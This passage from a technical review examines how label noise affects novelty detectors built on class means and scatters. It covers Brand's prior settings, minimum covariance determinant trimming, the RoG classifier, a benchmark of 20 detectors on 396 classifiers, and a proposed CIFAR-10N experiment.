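A low precision does help when the scatter is right and only the mean is wrong. Suppose the labels are clean, but a recalibrated instrument shifts every test measurement of class A by one standard deviation along one feature. With 200 test units and a scatter worth 247 observations, the model favours a novelty cluster by about 58 nats at a precision of 1,000, but favours the known class by about 6 nats at a precision of 10. At the higher precision, a shift of roughly half a standard deviation is enough to make the class look new. Whether the model should follow the shift depends on the application. A biologist may want a species to keep its name after a change of camera, while a food inspector may want to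 know that the whole batch has changed.

### The settings for novelty

Brand also has a prior weight for novelty, $a_0$. The weights for the known classes add up to one, so if $n_0$ of $M$ test units are in the novelty component, its expected share is

$$\frac{a_0+n_0}{a_0+1+M}.$$

With 300 of 950 units in the novelty component, raising the prior weight $a_0$ from 0.1 to 10 changes the component's expected share only from 31.6% to 32.3%. So in a large test set, a small prior weight can't stop the novelty component from absorbing a known class. The weight matters more in small test sets. With ten test units and none in the novelty component, raising $a_0$ from 0.1 to 1 raises the expected share from 0.9% to 8.3%.

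The concentration parameter $\gamma$ controls how finely the model divides novelty. Under the prior, two novel units have a $1/(1+\gamma)$ chance of sharing a cluster, which is 50% at $\gamma=1$ and 17% at $\gamma=5$. The expected number of clusters among 300 novel units rises from about six to about 21. Denti and colleagues compared these two values in a simulation with ten features and clean labels. Brand usually merged the smallest new class with another group at $\gamma=1$, and was more likely to keep that class separate at $\gamma=5$. Accuracy on the known classes was high throughout. The prior on the mean and scatter of new clusters made no appreciable difference in the same simulation.

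That prior, the *base measure*, can matter a great deal when the labels are bad. In the main simulation, it gave new clusters an expected variance of 1.43 in every direction, close to the true value of 1 for the two classes affected by label noise. A new cluster could therefore easily replace either class. An expected variance ten times larger would have lowered the support for a new cluster for the 200 units of A by about 52 nats. A contaminated class A whose mean and scatter were each worth 10 observations would then have kept its units by about 18 nats. If the mean were worth 10 observations but the scatter 247, the class would still have lost them by about 85 nats.

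A broader base measure also makes small new classes harder to find. In the same example, a compact new class of 20 units would incur a further penalty of about 19 nats, or nearly one nat per unit. Benedetti and colleagues chose a very broad base measure for their satellite images, with an expected scatter 37 times the covariance of the whole training set. Their version of Brand still found both hidden ground covers, though these had many test images.

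A base measure that is too flexible can also disrupt the known classes. When Denti and colleagues widened the prior on the new curves at the highest noise level, Brand put all 50 curves of one known class into the same novelty cluster as 47 curves of a new class. It also assigned that known class's label to 47 curves from another known class. With a tight prior on the new curves, Brand misplaced only two of the 300 curves.

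### What the 81-setting study tested

Benedetti and colleagues ran the broadest sensitivity study of variational Brand. They tried three values for each of four hyperparameters: the prior weight on the class shares (0.1 to 1), the concentration parameter (1 to 10), and the precision (1 to 10) and degrees of freedom (4 to 100) of new clusters. They tested all 81 combinations on 50 simulated datasets each, once with little overlap between classes and once with variances six times larger. Each known class had only 50 training units, so that the robust estimates would be less informative.

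With little overlap, the method did well at every setting. More overlap made it less accurate at all of them. In that case, high degrees of freedom for new clusters also lowered the adjusted Rand index slightly, because the novelty component captured some known units. Benedetti and colleagues conclude that the choice of settings does not affect the method.

That conclusion covers only the settings they varied. They didn't vary $\lambda$ or $\nu$ for the known classes or add label noise, so the study can't show how strongly a detector should tie a known class to a doubtful training estimate.

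### Sharing scatter between classes

Linderman and colleagues use the same prior for a different purpose, which is to model how similar the known classes are. They centre the scatter of each class on the average within-class scatter, so a larger $\nu$ pulls all classes towards one shared scatter. When $\nu$ is small, each class relies almost entirely on its own training units. They learn $\nu$ from the training data instead of asking the user to choose it.

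At the shared-scatter end, their model nearly reproduces the *relative Mahalanobis score*, a popular variant that compares an input's distance from the nearest class with its distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. They also show that the concentration parameter in their model adds the same amount to every input's log-odds of novelty, so it only moves the threshold and can't change AUROC. This holds because they score each input separately. In Brand, the settings for novelty can change which clusters form, and therefore how the inputs rank.

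The benefit of separate scatters depended on the data. The table gives AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training data (near) and those that don't (far).

| Scatter model | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis, one shared scatter | 89.8% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Separate full scatters with a shared prior | 90.6% | 93.5% | 70.7% | 86.3% |
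| Separate variances only, scaled together within each class | 88.3% | 90.7% | 81.0% | 90.7% |

Full scatters performed best on CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 512 features, but much worse than a shared scatter on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 768 features. Linderman and colleagues found that the full model stopped improving beyond about 128 features, which they attribute to overfitting. A single number $\nu$ may also be too crude a measure of confidence for a matrix with nearly 300,000 distinct entries.

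Linderman and colleagues didn't test label noise, but the formulas show how sharing would affect it. In the earlier example of ten equally large classes with noisy labels only in A, the variance of A along the diagonal is 14.5 and the average is 2.35. If the prior has the same weight as the class's own data, the variance of A falls to about 8.4, and that of each clean class rises from 1 to about 1.7. Sharing therefore reduces the distortion in A but introduces some into the clean classes. It doesn't help if every class is equally contaminated in the same direction. Learning $\nu$ from the data may weaken the correction, because a contaminated class makes the scatters look less alike and so favours a lower $\nu$.

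Gu and colleagues worry about the opposite error, a prior so confident that the model misses new categories whose scatter differs from that of the known ones. They treat $\nu-p-1$ as a number of observations, set it to half the average class size, and cap it. A fixed value of 10 did not work across their datasets. This prior describes new categories. Each known category starts from its own training examples, so the test stream shifts a category less when it has more of them.

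### A working rule

Gu and colleagues' treatment of known categories suggests that a prior in Brand should count for no more observations than the training data behind it. Denti and colleagues went well above this limit in the wheat test, where they set the precision to 1,000 and the degrees of freedom to 250 with only about 35 training kernels per class.

Trimming lowers the limit further. For a class of 300 units with 25% trimming, a reasonable precision is at most 225, the number of units kept. The scatter should count for fewer units, because Hubert and colleagues give an efficiency of 26.2% for two features, which makes 300 units equivalent to about 80. With these settings and a good estimate, A would keep its 200 units by about 12 nats, compared with 14 at the tightest setting in the table. With the contaminated estimate, it would still lose them by about 120. Moderate confidence therefore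 reduces the margin only slightly when the estimate is good, but it can't replace trimming.

If the labels are doubtful, the user should trim first, then fit the model twice, once at these settings and once with both $\lambda$ and $\nu$ much lower. If a known class keeps its units in only one of the fits, the user should inspect its training labels and check whether the test population has shifted. Lowering $\lambda$ alone is a reasonable response to a suspected shift in the mean, but it protects poorly against wrong labels from a distant class.

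This rule rests on calculations for Gaussian classes, one simulation with two precisions and one experiment on curves. None of the studies of Brand varied $\nu$ separately from $\lambda$ with noisy labels. A direct test would cross three training estimates (clean, trimmed and untrimmed) with several values of $\nu$ and $\lambda$. It would run each fit twice, starting once with the test units in the known classes and once with them in the novelty component. It should also include a version with clean labels and a shifted test population. If the calculations are right, lowering $\lambda$ alone will recover shifted classes but not contaminated ones, and fits from the two starting points will differ most often when $\nu$ and $\lambda$ are both low.

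## Is the damage in the class statistics or in the network's features?

In a detector built on a neural network, wrong labels can harm both the means and scatters that summarise each known class and the features that the network computes. If most of the harm is in the means and scatters, users can estimate them with the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) and keep their trained network unchanged. If most of it is in the features, better statistics would only describe a bad representation more accurately, and users would have to retrain the network or borrow features from another one.

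A network's features can distort novelty scores even when every label is correct. The Mahalanobis score once looked unstable on ImageNet, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that rescaling the features solved much of the problem. They conclude that the instability came from the geometry of the raw features rather than from measuring distance itself.

### The MCD on noise-trained networks

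Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, tried the cheaper repair on classifiers. Four of the six authors had brought the Mahalanobis score to neural networks a year earlier. Their robust generative classifier (RoG) takes a network already trained on noisy labels and replaces only its final step:

1. Compute the features of the training images and group them by recorded label.
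2. Apply the MCD to each group, keeping slightly more than half of the images.
3. Average the class scatters into one shared scatter, weighted by the number of images kept.
4. Assign each new image to the class under which its features have the highest Gaussian density.

They were encouraged by a two-dimensional map of the features of a network trained with 20% wrong labels, in which the mislabelled images lay scattered outside the clusters, like outliers. This is only suggestive, because such maps preserve neighbourhoods better than distances.

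A theorem gives conditions under which the method should work. Let a share $\delta$ of the images in each class have wrong labels. The correctly labelled images have mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and the mislabelled ones have variance $\sigma_{\text{out}}^2$. If the origin is at the mean of the mislabelled images, then with unlimited data the errors of the ordinary mean $\bar\mu_c$ and the MCD mean $\hat\mu_c$ approach

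$$\lVert\bar\mu_c-\mu_c\rVert_1\to\delta\,\lVert\mu_c\rVert_1,\qquad \lVert\hat\mu_c-\mu_c\rVert_1\to 0.$$

The ordinary mean moves a fraction $\delta$ of the way towards the mislabelled images, as in the earlier two-class calculation, and the MCD mean stays where it should. The proof compares subsets by the share $q$ of mislabelled images they contain. Such a subset has the covariance

$$(1-q)\,\sigma^2 I+q\,\sigma_{\text{out}}^2 I+q(1-q)\,\mu_c\mu_c^\top.$$

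The theorem assumes that mislabelled images are more widely scattered than correctly labelled ones ($\sigma_{\text{out}}^2>\sigma^2$). Including any mislabelled image in the subset then raises the covariance determinant, so the MCD selects only correctly labelled images, provided there are enough of them to fill the subset.

Uniform noise fits the assumption well, but human errors fit it less well because they often confuse one pair of classes. The MCD can still reject a distant cluster of equal spread because of the last term of the covariance. But that term shrinks as the classes get closer, and it vanishes if the network has memorised the wrong labels and moved the mislabelled images to the centre of the wrong class.

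Without the consistency factor, the MCD scatter falls short of the true scatter, though only by about 5% with 512 features. The theorem's further claim that the MCD scatter approaches the true scatter is therefore not quite right.

### How much accuracy the MCD recovered

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with uniform label noise. All rows for a given network come from the same training run. For the "several layers" rows, Lee and colleagues took a weighted average of the outputs of Gaussian classifiers built at different depths of the network, tuning the weights on validation images with noisy labels.

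| Final step | DenseNet, clean | DenseNet, 20% noise | DenseNet, 60% noise | ResNet, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94.1% | 81.0% | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary statistics, last layer | 94.2% | 85.1% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| MCD, last layer | 94.2% | 86.5% | 67.7% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary statistics, several layers | 94.0% | 87.4% | 69.8% | 46.5% |
| MCD, several layers | 94.2% | 87.4% | 75.5% | 54.6% |

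At 60% noise, the MCD on DenseNet's last layer recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to the noise. On ResNet it recovered less than a tenth. The remaining loss could lie in the features, or in statistics that the MCD failed to clean. The theorem doesn't cover this setting, because it requires fewer wrong labels than trimmed images. With 60% of the labels wrong, even if the MCD kept the best possible half of the images, at least one in five of those would be mislabeled.

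For both networks, ordinary statistics from several layers beat the MCD on the last layer alone, which suggests that label noise had damaged the features. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy based on the last layer fell sharply as noise rose, while earlier layers were more stable. They suggest two reasons. Earlier layers have fewer features, which makes the MCD harder to break, and networks tend to learn similar early layers whether the labels are clean or noisy. Of these, only the second can explain why ordinary statistics also did better with several layers, though averaging several classifiers probably helped too.

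Trimming may also explain less of RoG's gain on CIFAR-100 than it seems to. With 60% uniform noise, RoG with several layers raised ResNet's accuracy from 27.6% to 48.4%. But the MCD's default rule keeps $(N_c+d+1)/2$ images from a class of $N_c$ images with $d$ features. With 500 images and the 512 features of the last layer, that is 506, more than the class contains. The MCD could then trim nothing at that layer, so much of the gain must have come from the Gaussian classifier itself or from narrower layers.

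RoG's gains were much smaller with realistic label errors. Lee and colleagues trained weak classifiers on a twentieth of CIFAR-10 and used their guesses as labels for the other images, which made 32% to 38% of the labels wrong. RoG raised DenseNet's accuracy by only 1.1 to 1.9 points on these labels, compared with 9.5 points under 40% uniform noise. In one case, 68% of the labels were correct and the network trained on them was 67.2% accurate. The network had apparently learned the weak classifier's mistakes as a real pattern, and those mistakes no longer looked like outliers.

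RoG's gain was less predictable when all the mislabelled examples from a class received the same wrong label. At 40% such noise, RoG raised DenseNet's accuracy from 56.3% to 86.4%, but ResNet's only from 58.1% to 61.6%. A large gain therefore doesn't require the mislabelled examples to be widely scattered, although the theorem assumes they are.

All these figures measure classification, not novelty detection. As the earlier two-class example showed, estimates that classify the known classes well can still make a detector accept nearly every unit from a new class. Even when Lee and colleagues replaced 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images with pictures of other things, they measured only accuracy on the ten known classes.

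### Twenty detectors on 396 classifiers

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured novelty detection itself. They used four clean sets of labels and six real noisy ones, from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and Clothing1M. They also made two artificial copies of each noisy set with the same overall error rate, one with uniform noise and one that reproduced how often each class was mistaken for each other class. They trained three types of network (ResNet-18, MLP-Mixer and a compact transformer) on each of these 22 label sets, with three random seeds. They saved each network twice, once at its best accuracy on clean validation labels and once at the end of training, which gave 396 classifiers.

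They then added 20 detectors to each classifier without retraining it. The unfamiliar images came from seven collections: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, satellite pictures, food, household products and six ImageNet classes. For each pair of classifier and detector, they took the median AUROC across the seven collections.

On CIFAR-10, 9% wrong labels lowered the median AUROC across networks by more than 5%. The next table shows six of the detectors. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far an input's features lie from the main directions of the training features. At many depths of the network, GRAM compares the correlations between an input's features with the range seen in each known class.

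| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% human errors | 40% human errors | 40% uniform noise | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 82.9% | 76.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 80.1% | 75.0% |
| ViM | 95.7% | 89.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% | 81.4% | 75.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 75.7% |
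| Energy | 91.3% | 84.9% | 83.0% | 77.4% | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 91.3% | 85.2% | 82.5% | 80.1% | 79.9% | 70.9% |

Each figure comes from the best of 18 networks, chosen by AUROC on the test images. A user with no examples of the new classes couldn't choose a network this way, so typical results would be worse.

Detectors that measure distance in feature space held up best. Only five of the 20 detectors reached 90% on any noisy label set: GRAM, ViM, nearest neighbours, the Mahalanobis score and a version of it that combines several layers. GRAM and the multi-layer Mahalanobis score also lost the least AUROC for a given loss of accuracy, which fits the finding that label noise damages early layers less. But both worked best on ResNet-18 and were often worse than chance on the other two network types.

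This ranking may not extend to networks trained to resist noise. Mao and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score and several related detectors on some of these networks, and none did better than the energy score. They leave a full comparison of distance-based detectors to future work.

At equal error rates, the three kinds of noise had similar effects on accuracy, but uniform noise harmed detection the most and real errors the least. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that when errors concentrate on certain classes or images, a network can learn which ones are doubtful. Errors spread at random make it less confident about everything, so familiar inputs become harder to tell from new ones. They recommend uniform noise as a worst-case test.

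The best results for the Mahalanobis score don't follow that order. With 9% wrong labels, its highest AUROC was 87.9% for human errors and 93.0% for uniform noise. With 17% wrong labels, it was 92.4% for human errors and 87.5% for uniform noise. So a Mahalanobis detector that passes a test with uniform noise could still do worse on human labels.

### A score that ignores the labels

The nearest-neighbour score can roughly separate damage to the class statistics from damage to the features. It uses the training images but not their labels, so wrong labels can affect it only through the features.

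In the table above, the AUROC of the score that uses no class statistics fell by 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% human errors, compared with 9.3 points for the Mahalanobis score, which depends on them. With 40% uniform noise, the losses were 9.5 and 6.9 points, respectively. On CIFAR-100, they were 7.6 and 5.1 points. The two scores therefore lost about as much as each other, which is strong evidence that noisy training damages features, as Al Azad and Ibrahim argue.

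The difference between the two losses doesn't measure the damage to the statistics, though. The two scores may respond differently to the same change in the features, and each figure comes from the network on which that score performed best.

Label noise doesn't always make the features worse. On Clothing1M, the best nearest-neighbour AUROC was 85.3% with clean labels and 85.5% when 38% of the labels were wrong. The best Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 87.1% with clean labels to 91.0% with the noisy ones. One possible reason is that a network that confuses sweaters with other knitwear can still distinguish clothing from satellite pictures.

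The earlier comparison of CLIP with a fully retrained network supports the same conclusion as the CIFAR results. But later training can still damage pretrained features. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on half of the classes in a set of bird species and a set of aircraft models, with uniform label noise. Images of the remaining species or models served as the unfamiliar ones. AUROC moved towards 50% with more noise, and also when the unseen classes were harder to tell from the known ones. The noisy labels could change both the features and any class statistics, so this experiment can't show how much of the damage came from each.

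### Misclassified inputs that look new

Some of the lost AUROC comes from known inputs that the network misclassifies. AUROC is an average over known inputs, so if a network classifies a share $a$ of them correctly,

$$\text{AUROC}=a\,A_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ compares correctly classified known inputs with unfamiliar ones, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ does the same for misclassified known inputs. Suppose a detector scores 95% on the first comparison and 50% on the second. With an accuracy of 95%, its overall AUROC is 92.8%. If label noise lowers the accuracy to 65%, its AUROC falls to 79.3%, although it separates each group from unfamiliar inputs exactly as well as before.

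Many detectors behave roughly like this. The median $A_{\text{wrong}}$ for softmax confidence was about 50%, no better than chance, and hardly depended on the network's accuracy. GRAM, ViM and the two Mahalanobis scores had medians of 60% or more, and no other median exceeded 55%. Higher accuracy reduces the number of mistakes, but those that remain still look new, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues dispute the advice that a better classifier is all a good detector needs.

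A novelty score that also flags the classifier's mistakes helps a medical system that withholds doubtful answers, but it would make a food inspector looking for an unknown adulterant sort through many ordinary samples. In their supplement, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show that 16 of the 20 detectors were better at finding the classifier's mistakes than at finding unfamiliar images. Only GRAM and the two Mahalanobis scores were clearly better at finding unfamiliar images.

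Robust statistics may not resolve this confusion. Suppose noisy training puts a misclassified truck's features in the gap between two clusters, where a new class also lies. An untrimmed fit overestimates the scatter, so both get low novelty scores. Trimming raises both scores enough to flag them, which catches the new class but also rejects the truck. The network would have to give them different features to separate them.

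Mao and colleagues looked for signs of this in the features of networks trained on CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a set of features effectively varies in. It was 50 to 69 for correctly classified images, 35 to 42 for unfamiliar ones and 23 to 30 for misclassified ones. By this measure, misclassified images were closer to unfamiliar images than to correctly classified ones. They attribute this to noisy training but don't give the same figures for networks trained on clean labels, so they don't rule out that some of these images are simply hard to recognise.

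### Many noisy labels or a few clean ones

One result from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues is awkward for supporters of robust estimation. Some detectors use class labels again after training to compute their statistics. For these detectors, the team compared using the noisy labels of the full training set (50,000 images on CIFAR) with using the clean labels of a small validation set (1,000 images).

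The Mahalanobis score did better with the noisy training labels. The significance test gives a value between 0 and 1, where 0 is a clear win and 0.5 or more is no evidence of one. The Mahalanobis score got 0.19 and the relative Mahalanobis score got 0. The paper concludes that quantity often matters more than quality, even when over 30% of the labels are wrong.

GRAM was an exception and did slightly better with the clean set. It records the range of values in each class, and a single stray image can widen that range, so it makes sense that it depends more on clean data.

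The comparison changes the quality of the labels and the number of images at the same time, and a short calculation shows how much the number matters. The shared scatter equals the scatter of all the images around the overall mean $\hat\mu$, minus the scatter of the class means:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shared}}=\hat\Sigma_{\text{total}}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu)(\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu)^\top.$$

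The first term does not depend on the labels, and the second has rank at most $K-1$ however the images are labelled. Replacing clean labels with noisy ones can therefore change the shared scatter in at most $2(K-1)$ directions. With ten classes and 512 features, that is at most 18 directions, and the scatter is unchanged in the other 494.

A small clean set has no such bias, but its estimates have random errors in all 512 directions. By random-matrix theory, variances estimated from 1,000 images range from about 0.08 to 3.0 times their true values, depending on the direction. With 50,000 images, the range is only 0.81 to 1.21. The estimated class means also have random errors. The squared Mahalanobis distance between an estimated mean and the true one is, on average, the number of features divided by the number of images in the class. This average is 5.1 with 100 images per class and 0.1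 with 5,000. On CIFAR-100, the clean set has only about ten images per class, and the average rises to 51.

So the noisy training labels could give the better result even if they did considerable harm. The 18 directions are also disproportionately important because they include the lines between classes, where a new class can go undetected.

A third difference between the two sets is that the network has seen the training images but not the validation images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that tight clusters often form on the training set but not on the test set. Validation images should therefore represent future inputs better, yet the larger training set still gave better results.

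The supplement repeats the comparison for networks trained on clean labels, where both sets have good labels. Any gap there must come from the size of the sets or from the network having been trained on one of them. That gap would be a baseline for the noisy results, but making the two sets the same size would be a better test.

This finding is not evidence against the MCD, which the benchmark did not include. Even after trimming a quarter of the 50,000 training images, the MCD would keep more than 37 times as many images as the clean set contains. The relevant comparison is between trimmed and untrimmed estimates from the *same* images.

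### The nearest direct tests

No study published by early December 2026 appears to make that comparison for novelty detection on networks trained with wrong labels. The closest studies used the MCD on network features, but with contamination other than wrong labels.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, grouped screens from Atari games by the action a trained program chose. They estimated a mean and scatter for each action, with and without the MCD, and in some tests they contaminated the screens used for these estimates. They then tested how well each version detected unfamiliar inputs, which were screens with random noise, screens altered to mislead the program, and screens from other games. The MCD version did significantly better than the ordinary one or about as well.

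This experiment isolates the effect of the statistics, because the program and its features stayed fixed. But the contamination was in the screens, not the labels, which were the program's own choices of action. The experiment therefore supports robust estimation on good features, but doesn't show what happens when wrong labels have shaped the features.

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines the MCD with features from pretrained models to detect machine-written text, false statements by language models, watermarks and altered inputs. The method allows for contamination in the reference examples, such as human-written texts, and estimates several classes jointly so that they can share part of their covariance. One version of the estimator discards single feature values instead of whole examples. This could keep more data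 when only a few features are corrupt, but a wrong label makes the whole example wrong for its class.

Their detector also trains a final classifier on the scores of both normal and abnormal examples. A novelty detector has no examples of the new classes to train on, so success on these tasks wouldn't establish how well the MCD protects it.

### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would vary the labels used to train the network separately from the labels used to compute the statistics. CIFAR-10N suits this test because every image has a clean label and several noisy ones.

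The team would train one network on clean labels and one on noisy labels, using the same 25,000 images. For each network, it would compute class statistics from the other 25,000 images, which neither network has seen, using clean labels, noisy labels, and noisy labels after trimming by the MCD. The clean and noisy labels would cover the same images, so sample size could not favour either set. Trimming removes images, so the team should also recompute the clean-label and noisy-label statistics after discarding the same number at random.

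With about 2,500 images per class, 512 features are too many for an accurate MCD estimate. An unsupervised method could reduce them to 100, which would leave about 19 images per feature after trimming a quarter of the images.

Suppose the test gave these AUROCs, which are invented:

| Network trained on | Statistics from clean labels | From noisy labels | From noisy labels, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
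| Clean labels | 95% | 91% | 94% |
| Noisy labels | 88% | 85% | 87% |

The total loss is ten points, from 95% to 85%. Clean statistics on the noisy network would recover three of them, and the other seven would be due to the features. The MCD would recover two of the three. The split depends slightly on the order of the steps, because noisy statistics cause a loss of four points on the clean network and three on the noisy one. A user with these results should retrain first and treat trimming as an extra that takes little work.

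The team should repeat the test with several random seeds and with human and uniform label noise at equal rates. They should also include new classes that resemble the known ones, and report results for misclassified known images separately. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, 40% of the labels are wrong, so the MCD would need to keep only about half of each class.

The team should also compute the trimmed statistics from the 25,000 images that trained the noisy network, as most users would. If the MCD works on the unseen images but not on the training images, the obstacle is memorisation, and the network's features are still good enough for new inputs. The user could then hold out part of the noisy data from training and compute the class statistics from it, without needing special training methods. If even clean labels on unseen images give poor detection, the features are at fault and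 no estimator can fix the problem.
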